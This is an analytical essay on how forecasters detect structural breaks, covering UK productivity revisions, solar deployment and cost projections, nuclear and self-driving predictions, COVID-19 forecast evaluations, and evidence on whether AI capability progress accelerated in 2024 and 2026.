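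After 2017 the OBR still expected more growth than most other forecasters, including the Bank of England. In March 2025 it projected that growth in output per hour would rise from 0.2% in 2025 to 1.1% in 2026 (*Budget 2025 how to cure the UK's low productivity*, 2025). In November 2025 it again reduced the recovery it expected, and forecast that trend growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

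Ten months later, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new version of the past:

| Measure and period | Old average growth | New average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, 2007–2019 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Output per hour, 2009–2019 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Output per hour, 2010–2024 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Output per worker, 2010–2024 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The first row comes from the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), the second from Taylor's *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (2026), and the last two from the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026).

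The ONS had been taking average hours directly from a household survey. Taylor, who heads its productivity statistics, explains that this increasingly overstated how long people worked. The main problem was holidays, because for several years the survey implied that full-time employees took less leave than the legal minimum. The new method assumes that they take their full entitlement. The OBR calls that a strong assumption, and the ONS is still investigating it, so these numbers may change again.

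The revision makes the OBR's earlier optimism look less unreasonable. If the forecaster in the example above had seen growth of 1.0% a year instead of 0.4%, the estimate after seven years would have been 1.4%. But the revision hardly changes output per worker, which matters most for wages and tax revenue, because Britons were working fewer hours than the old figures showed as well as producing more per hour. A forecaster who predicted output per hour correctly but expected hours to hold steady would still have overestimated income.

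Even the date of the British slowdown is uncertain. In *The UK Productivity Slowdown*, Martin (2026) argues that underlying growth began to weaken before the crisis, and that productivity would have stopped growing in mid-2006 without an unusual boom in finance and insurance. If the slowdown did begin earlier, forecasters took a year or two longer to notice it than estimates based on the later date suggest.

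The OBR may now face a break in the other direction. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, calculated from payroll records that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The household survey showed a rise of only 0.3%. Before the November 2025 cut, two analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics had already pointed to tax data showing faster growth and objected, in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*, to assuming that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever.

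In October 2026 the OBR left its view of the underlying trend almost unchanged, with growth reaching 1.1% in 2031. The ONS had published its revisions after the OBR finished its main forecast, and the OBR will consider them in the next one. Waiting is defensible because annual growth is volatile. On the new method, output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) shows annual growth of 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the next quarter. Even if the 2.5% were a full year's figure, the simple rule would raise an estimate of 1.0% to only about 1.2%.

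The OBR's reviews can't settle such questions quickly. The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines projections for 2024–25, the earliest of which were made almost six years before, in July 2020. It concludes that the 2022 energy price shock may have contributed to weak productivity, but that its effect is hard to separate from others. Three months after the report, the ONS revised its productivity data.

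### Solar power

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The Economist, in *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (2024), adds that the campaign group Greenpeace had projected 921 GW for 2030. Even that was too low, because capacity reached 1,419 GW in 2023.

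Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared projections from successive editions of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Each projection starts near the latest figure for yearly installations and then stays almost flat, while actual installations rise steeply. The chart resembles Castle and Hendry's hedgehog chart of forecasts of US output.

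The modellers accepted each new level almost in full, then assumed that growth would more or less stop there. Suppose annual installations grow by 25% a year and a forecaster expects them to stay flat. After five years, annual installations are about three times the forecast, and the five-year total is about twice the forecast. If the forecaster starts again from the new level with the same assumption, the next forecast will be just as wrong.

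#### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA defends the *World Energy Outlook* by saying that it contains scenarios, not forecasts. For years, its main scenario has shown what would happen under policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments often went further. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity, and China later supported solar on an enormous scale. If a scenario holds policy fixed and policy then changes, the difference between the scenario and the outcome isn't necessarily a forecasting error.

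But a scenario also includes predictions about more than policy, such as how fast costs will fall and how quickly buyers will respond. In the main scenario of the *World Energy Outlook 2023*, the world installs 500 GW of solar in 2030, although factories might by then be able to make more than 1,200 GW of panels a year. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted almost 600 GW installed in 2024. Policy changes are unlikely to explain why the world reached the 2030 figure about a year after the IEA published it.

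The IEA also publishes market forecasts, to which the defence doesn't apply. *Renewables 2022* forecast almost 30% more growth in renewable capacity over five years than the IEA had forecast a year earlier, its largest upward revision until then.

In *Renewables 2025*, the IEA lowered its forecast of renewable capacity growth to 2030 by about 5%, mainly because the United States was ending tax credits early and China was replacing guaranteed prices with market-based ones. The IEA expected about 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity from 2025 to 2030. Around four fifths of that was solar, or roughly 600 GW a year, close to the 2024 level. The IEA had therefore caught up with the current level of annual installations but was again forecasting little further growth. This time it had specific reasons to expect a pause, so the flat forecast alone doesn't show that its earlier bias persisted.

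#### Asking experts or extending the trend

Cost forecasts have a similar record. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists one by one for a best estimate and a range, such as a cost they think has only a 10% chance of proving too high. The alternative is to extend past data with a formula. The most common one is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

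cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, a sets the starting cost, and b determines how fast costs fall. In a simpler formula, often called Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared experts' past cost estimates for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019, and did the same for forecasts from formulas fitted only to data from before each forecast. The formulas' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and market changes had altered the energy sector, which would mean the trends themselves had broken.

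Energy models were less accurate than simple trends. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23% drop in costs, compared with about 80% at the actual rate.

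Way and colleagues blame the forecasting errors on limits built into the models. Many models set a minimum cost for solar, a maximum growth rate, or a cap on its share of electricity. Solar kept passing these limits because modellers had set them far too conservatively, although it was sensible to include limits, since every technology eventually slows down and a power grid needs electricity at night.

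Errors about cost and deployment also reinforce each other. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of capacity, a typical estimate for solar panels. Growth from 23 to 244 GW is 3.4 doublings and would lower costs by 53%, while growth to 1,419 GW is almost six doublings and would lower them by about 73%. A modeller who expects slow deployment will therefore predict high costs, which will seem to confirm the slow deployment.

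### Breaks that failed to come or to last

Forecasters who had been slow to see the 1990s revival then overestimated how long it would last. In January 2001 the CBO expected productivity to grow by 2.7% a year over about the next decade, 1.4 points more than it had forecast in 1995. The simple rule's forecast had risen by only 0.8 points. Many commentators were then writing about a "new economy" in which computers and the internet had permanently raised growth. The CBO projected budget surpluses of $5.6 trillion over ten years, which helped make the case for large tax cuts. The surpluses soon disappeared, though more because of the 2001 recession, the tax cuts and new spending than because of productivity.

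Data revisions also contributed to the optimism. Productivity growth in 2000 was first reported as 4.4%, but by 2004 that figure had been revised to 2.8%. After the recession, the CBO cut its estimate to 2.2%, just before the strongest years. Productivity rose by almost 5% in 2002 and more than 4% in 2003, and the lasting slowdown came later. The break was real, but it didn't last long enough to justify a forecast for the whole decade.

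Nuclear power never became as cheap as its American promoters predicted. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". A 2008 Congressional Budget Office study, *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, compares estimated and actual construction costs for 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Actual costs averaged about three times the estimates, even excluding financing costs. The overrun was 109% for reactors begun in 1966–67 and 281% for those begun in 1974–75.

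The estimates did respond to experience. Between the first and last groups of reactors, the estimated cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.7, but the actual cost rose by a factor of 3.4. Estimators got feedback late because a reactor could take ten years to build, and costs kept rising in the meantime. Regulators also tightened safety rules during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so some of the overruns were hard to foresee.

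Companies building self-driving cars made more precise predictions. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021, but it later abandoned the plan. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was operating in several American cities. These companies had cars and shares to sell, so their predictions are weaker evidence about expert judgement than the productivity forecasts. The predictions were also wrong mainly about the date and scale of the change, and less about whether it would happen.

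### What separates the cases

Noise in the data can explain much of forecasters' delay in recognizing changes in American productivity growth. A forecaster who trusted the first few good years would often have been wrong, and the simple rule, which deliberately reacts slowly, did about as well as anyone could expect. Noise can't explain the slow adjustment of solar projections, because solar installations grew in most years by far more than any plausible measurement error, and the growth continued for two decades.

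Fast feedback didn't help much either, because solar modellers used it to correct the starting point of each projection but didn't change the growth assumption. The OBR did something similar before 2017, accepting each disappointing year and moving the expected recovery further into the future. Despite many years of contrary evidence, solar modellers kept assuming a limit on growth, and the OBR kept assuming that British productivity growth would return to its pre-crisis rate. Both long-run assumptions came from outside the recent data.

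Forecasts of nuclear power and self-driving cars had the opposite problem, because people predicted a break before there was a record to extend. A working prototype shows that a technology is possible, but it is little evidence of what the hundredth reactor will cost or how often a car will meet a situation its designers never considered. Solar costs, by contrast, had been falling for decades by the 2010s. A forecaster who extended cost trends would have done fairly well on solar and would not have predicted cheap nuclear power from the American data of the 1970s. The same method would have done badly on productivity in 2001, when the recent trend was short, noisy and partly a product of figures that statisticians later revised.

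Official forecasters also have reasons unrelated to the evidence to revise their forecasts slowly. When the OBR lowers its productivity forecast, it can force the government to find billions of pounds in tax rises or spending cuts, and reversing the change a year later would damage the OBR's credibility. The IEA advises governments that have to secure energy supplies, so it may prefer projections that don't rely on rapid growth continuing. Neither motive is easy to test. The United States offers a partial check, because SPF respondents are anonymous and their forecasts don't constrain government budgets, yet their productivity estimates followed the CBO's closely through the late 1990s. This suggests institutional caution was not the main cause of the delay there.

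## Pandemic forecasts scored week by week

Forecasters of COVID-19 cases and deaths could often check their forecasts within weeks, whereas those who misjudged the inflation that followed the pandemic had to wait about a year. COVID-19 forecasters also usually gave ranges or probabilities, so researchers can test their confidence as well as their central estimates. These forecasters faced several breaks in two years as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns, new variants spread and people got vaccinated. Some of these changes lasted only weeks or months, but each altered how fast the virus spread, so earlier growth rates no longer held.

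### Experts in the first months

From February to May 2020, 41 infectious disease modellers took part in 13 weekly surveys about the US outbreak, with about 19 answering each week. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights.

At the start of each week, the experts forecast how many confirmed cases the country would have by Sunday. The panel's median forecast was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys, but the average error fell to 2.5% in the next nine. The experts began getting feedback on their earlier forecasts on March 9, the week of the fourth survey, so they seem to have removed a large bias within about a month.

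They may have learned less than this suggests. The number was a running total, which becomes easier to forecast as an outbreak slows. If the total grows by 10% in a week, someone who predicts no growth is only 9% too low. The small average error also hides at least one large miss. In the week of the fifth survey, the panel's published 80% interval was 7,061 to 24,180 cases (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*), but the actual figure was 33,404.

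McAndrew and Reich nevertheless report that all 13 of the panel's 90% intervals contained the outcome. Both statements can be true if the upper end of that week's 90% interval was at least 38% higher than that of the 80% interval, or if the researchers recalculated the intervals for the later paper. This record would not show that the panel was too cautious, because well-calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 0.25).

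The total rose to 139,061 the following week, doubling about every 3.4 days, partly because testing was expanding. At that pace, a forecast of half the true number is only about 3.4 days behind.

The panel did better on the year's death toll than its early case forecasts would suggest. In mid-March, when the United States had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, the panel put the probability of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of 2020 at about 45%. A model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000. The actual count was 336,802. The panel's median was too low in all five surveys, ranging from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. Every interval contained the outcome, but the intervals were extremely wide, and the one from March 30 extended to 1.7 million.

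In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 2,086 members of the British public and 140 epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians in Britain. Respondents made four estimates for the end of 2020, each with a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained it |
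|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in Britain | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, Britain | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, when they should have contained three. The laypeople's ranges contained 0.5, or 0.7 among those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

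The experts' median for British deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5. They were nearly right about how deadly the virus was in Britain but expected too few people to catch it. They put the worldwide death rate at more than twice the later estimate, so they weren't optimistic about everything. The last three outcomes are estimates, and the questions are too closely related to count as four independent tests. Respondents also had to give a single best number before the range, which tends to make ranges too narrow.

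### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A much larger record comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a University of Massachusetts laboratory and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in April 2020. Every week, teams from universities, companies and government submitted forecasts for the next four weeks, each with several ranges. The Hub combined them into one forecast, called an ensemble. It also produced a naive baseline, which uses the latest weekly count as its forecast and bases its ranges on the size of past changes.

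Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, were more accurate than the baseline. The ensemble's error score was 39% lower than the baseline's, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was more accurate overall because it was rarely among the worst.

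The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes. Of its 14,260 forecasts for states, about 1,430 missed, twice as many as the roughly 710 expected from a calibrated forecaster. Coverage for the individual models ranged from 31% to 93%.

Case forecasts were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' case counts, even one week ahead.

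Coverage fell below 50% again while the Delta and Omicron waves were growing. In the last set of forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, case counts for most locations fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals at every horizon from one to four weeks. The CDC then stopped publishing case forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster's 95% interval for a state is 8,000 to 12,000 cases, but intervals like this contain only half of the outcomes. If errors are normally distributed, there are two simple explanations. The forecasts may be centred correctly but have a true spread almost three times the stated one, or the stated spread may be right but outcomes cluster around 12,000 instead of 10,000. Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising, so at least part of the problem was the centre.

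The scoring rule helps explain how a baseline that never predicts change could beat so many teams. For each interval, the weighted interval score counts

(α/2) × width of the interval + distance by which the outcome misses it

where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, or 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome is 13,000 cases, the interval from 8,000 to 12,000 scores 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. An interval from 6,000 to 14,000 scores only 200, and lower is better. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline outscored most teams during rises and falls only because its ranges were wider.

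### Knowing the level and missing the turn

Forecasters started each week with a new count, so they could quickly correct a mistake about the current level. They were much worse at predicting when a wave would start or end. Lopez and colleagues labelled each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or low point, and checked which direction the forecasts had predicted. Teams had recognised the trend by the time it was ending, so they forecast increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and often forecast decreases for weeks that turned out to be low points.

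Cramer and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasts of deaths during four waves, from the summer of 2020 in the South to the Delta wave a year later. Models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but they were very wide.

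A hypothetical wave shows why weekly corrections don't prevent this. Cases double every two weeks, peak sharply and then halve every two weeks. A forecaster who always expects the latest count to continue will be too low by a factor of four in most four-week forecasts made during the rise. A forecaster who extends the growth will be right for most of the rise, but at the peak will predict four times the current count when the outcome will be a quarter of it, which is 16 times too high.

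A sensible forecaster who doesn't know when the turn will come therefore predicts something in between, which is too low on the way up and too high on the way down. So errors in one direction during a wave don't prove slow learning. Cramer and colleagues also warn that scoring only the turning points, chosen in hindsight, could reward forecasters who constantly predict dramatic changes. But forecasters who are unsure of the direction should give wide ranges, and most teams' ranges were too narrow.

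Forecasters probably did better on deaths because they had an early signal. People who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive some time before, so a rise in cases usually comes before a rise in deaths, and 24 of the 28 death models used case data. Case forecasters had no early signal as reliable. Also, only three of the 26 case models assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period, although such changes can make a wave rise or fall.

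Human judgement may have helped here. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises comparisons from Germany, Poland and Britain in which human forecasters tended to beat the models on cases but did worse than the model ensemble on deaths.

### Did forecasters learn from one wave to the next?

Forecasters showed little sign of getting better at predicting turns. Death forecasts had the same pattern of errors in the summer of 2021 as a year earlier, and the case ensemble's worst scores came at the end of the period, as Omicron spread. Some teams may have learned something that these scores don't show. Omicron may have been harder to forecast than earlier waves, teams joined, left or changed their models, and home testing changed what a reported case meant.

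Past accuracy was a weak guide to later accuracy. The Hub built a second ensemble that gave more weight to models that had done well, but for cases it did no better than the simple median of all models. McAndrew and Reich gained little by weighting their experts by past performance. The LNQ team, which adjusted the weights in its own ensemble by hand after each week's results, had the best overall record on cases, but it stopped submitting in June 2021 and so never forecast the Delta or Omicron waves.

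Weekly feedback probably helped less than one might expect because most weeks gave forecasters no evidence about when waves turn. Between July 2020 and December 2021, a team could check its forecasts against more than 70 weekly counts, but it could test its assumptions about turns on only the country's few large waves, each with different causes. Even the students in Li, Massey and Wu's study, who practised on 20 series under rules that never changed, improved only slightly.

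Forecasters elsewhere had similar problems. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers forecasts by 13 teams during the second wave, from October to December 2020. The researchers published their evaluation plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a flattering test afterwards. The teams' forecast ranges were generally too narrow. Several models beat a simple baseline on deaths up to four weeks ahead, but they beat it on cases only over shorter periods.

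The weakness outlasted the worst of the pandemic in forecasts of flu admissions to US hospitals. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season. In the second season, the figures were 86% and 78%. When admissions rose quickly and peaked in the winter of 2022–23, only one model, which relied on human judgement, kept its coverage above 80%.

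Two papers have tested new methods on old data. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) used the COVID-19 data as they stood at the time of each forecast, and its intervals contained roughly the stated share of outcomes. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026) tested models trained without any COVID-19 data. Some of these models also used information about variants, which could provide the early signal that case forecasters had lacked. These results suggest that better-calibrated ranges were achievable, but a new outbreak would be a harder test because the researchers designed their methods after seeing how the waves had gone.

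### When a vaccine would arrive

Vaccine forecasters had no weekly count to check their forecasts against, and many relied on history. The mumps vaccine, then the fastest ever approved, had taken four years, as Akpan (2020) noted in *Why a coronavirus vaccine could take way longer than a year*. The vaccine researcher Peter Hotez told Akpan that 12 to 18 months "would be absolutely unprecedented", though he said new technology and enough money might make it possible. Jacobson (2020), in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine*, put the usual time at 10 to 15 years but reported that other experts considered 12 to 18 months, or even less, plausible.

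In summer 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues surveyed 28 vaccine specialists for *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022). The specialists' median estimate was that the American or Canadian public would be able to get a vaccine in September or October 2021. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after its developers had designed it, and the general public could get one in late spring 2021, several months earlier than the specialists had estimated. Laypeople in both countries gave similar dates to the specialists, whose expertise therefore gave them no advantage on this question.

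Through the summer of 2020, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu's *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* followed a panel of 10 experts in vaccines and infectious disease and 11 forecasters with top records on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Not all of them answered every month.

| Asked in 2020 | Median date for approval | 80% interval | Months too late |
|---|---|---|---|
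| June | May 2021 | November 2020 to August 2022 | 5 |
| July | April 2021 | October 2020 to July 2022 | 4 |
| August | February 2021 | September 2020 to September 2022 | 2 |
| September | January 2021 | October 2020 to November 2021 | 1 |

The panel cut its error from about five months to one in a single summer, and all four intervals contained the actual date. But in June and July the question covered any kind of approval in the United States or the European Union, while from August it covered emergency authorisation in the United States. A US emergency authorisation would also have satisfied the old question, so consistent forecasters would never have given the old question a later date than the new one. The new wording may, however, have reminded them of a faster route they had neglected. If so, some of the improvement came from the change in wording rather than from news.

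The panel also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In August its median forecast for the efficacy of a vaccine with emergency authorisation was 50%, the minimum that the US regulator had said it would accept. The first authorised vaccine had an efficacy of 95%. The experts' forecasts for both deaths and vaccines stayed too close to what happens in normal times. They expected too few deaths and a later, less effective vaccine, so neither general optimism nor general pessimism explains both errors.

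Superforecasters changed their minds even more. In late May 2020 they gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Saloni Dattani, a researcher and forecaster writing in UnHerd (2020), put their average forecast at 5% in May, 70% in September and 98% in December.

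Dattani suspected that the forecasters had been influenced by cautious statements from experts and had started from normal vaccine development times. The normal process no longer applied in 2020, because developers had unprecedented funding and ran several trial phases in parallel.

To move from 5% to 70%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 44 times as likely if a vaccine will arrive in time as if it won't. Starting from 9%, the evidence must be 24 times as likely. Early trial results over the summer were promising, but forecasters could already have known in May about the funding, the parallel trials and the virus's slow mutation. The May probabilities were therefore probably too low. One success can't prove this, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and Dattani, who had expected an early vaccine, was writing after the good news had arrived. A serious side effect in one of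 the large trials could have made the May forecasts look accurate.

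## Whether AI progress has had structural breaks

Researchers disagree about whether and how often the pace of AI progress has changed, whereas lockdowns and new variants clearly changed how fast COVID-19 spread. AI may have improved at a steady exponential rate that people misread. Its growth rate may have jumped one or more times and otherwise stayed constant. Or its growth rate may be rising continuously.

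Suppose AI ability doubles a certain number of times a year, and a forecaster always expects last year's number to repeat.

| Picture of progress | Doublings in four successive years | Forecasts for years two to four |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Correct every year |
| One break | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Too low by a factor of two in year three, then correct |
| Continuing acceleration | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Too low by a factor of two every year |

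People who think in absolute amounts underestimate even steady exponential growth. If AI can do one-hour tasks in the first year, four-hour tasks in the second and 16-hour tasks in the third, someone who expects another gain of 12 hours will predict 28 hours for the fourth year, when the answer is 64. But that forecaster only has to learn the growth rate once. After a structural break, errors from before the break are a poor guide to the new rate. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, a forecaster who keeps correcting their estimate of it still never catches up, as with the rising productivity trend described earlier.

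### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard AI tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index to score 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to those 17 scores. The best fit among 5,000 possible break dates was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

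The estimated date of the break is imprecise, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The evidence for a break over a single straight line is moderate, and someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the break about an 85% chance. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, so this analysis can't distinguish a break from continuing acceleration.

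Forecasters could hardly have noticed the break when it happened. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the record in April 2024 was only 1.5 points higher, so the recent data then pointed to a slowdown. METR, which tests what AI models can do, suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up, but it had only six data points. Epoch AI's analysis used data from up to 20 months after the estimated break.

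The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too low. By the end of 2025 Todd had switched to the faster trend. Splitting the difference was reasonable with so little data, but it meant the forecasts would be wrong whichever trend continued.

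Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to four measures of ability, using only data up to a certain date, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three measures showed acceleration. The best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate, higher and steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the form of the growth remains uncertain.

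The fourth measure, based on a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies may not have trained models for this skill. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a break. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

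In its latest revision, with data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It no longer estimates the date of the break, and instead starts the new trend line with the first reasoning models in September 2024. On that date the new line is almost 5 points above the old one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Extending the old line to June 2026 would have predicted a record of about 144, but the actual record was 162. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that error, and the faster growth for nearly all the rest.

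The index has followed a straight line since September 2024. By September 2026 the record was slightly below that line, so this index shows no sign of a second break.

### How benchmarks can mislead

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI finds a break in this series too, with progress accelerating by 40% in October 2024.

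In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how this affected the doubling time.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models released since 2024, METR's old tasks imply that the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, and its new tasks imply about seventeenfold. The models themselves hadn't changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The two calculations also use slightly different sets of models. The longest series hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.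 Comparing an old estimate for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would show extra acceleration that came only from the change of tasks.

A benchmark can also hide a break when it runs out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the longest task takes a person 30 hours, models with horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours will both complete almost every task, so the tenfold improvement will barely change the score. METR (2026) reported that even the enlarged task set had almost run out of hard tasks.

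Whether AI can complete a task depends even more on the kind of task than on its length. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 14 hours on METR's tasks. For software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that the best public models in March had a horizon of between a month and several years.

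Epoch AI's index has a different weakness, which is that its scale has no natural unit. A smooth acceleration on this scale could be a straight line on another equally defensible one. A sudden bend would survive a change of scale, but 17 noisy data points are too few to distinguish a sudden bend from a gradual one.

### A possible second break

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model looked like the start of another acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Mythos was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index but showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably contains more programming tasks. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

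Todd doubted that AI was already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but an outside estimate was 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that the smaller productivity gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main estimate, which is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively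 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its earlier scores may have been too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the conclusion. A second break is plausible, but the evidence for the 2024 break is much stronger because that break appears in several companies' models and in public data.

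### Will AI research accelerate itself?

If AI programs can do AI research, better programs will produce still better ones. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that soon after AI can fully automate this research, companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and could improve the software without waiting for new chip factories. Its economic model compares this feedback with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

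Suppose automated researchers take a year to double their own effectiveness. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, progress speeds up: the second doubling takes nine months, because the researchers are now twice as effective, and the third takes about seven. If nothing else intervened, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, progress slows down, with the second taking a year and a half and the third over two years.

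Bottlenecks could also stop the loop early. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding helps only until other work holds researchers back. If they spend half their time on work that coding can't replace, even instant coding can at most double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions, and full automation would presumably speed up the rest of the work too.

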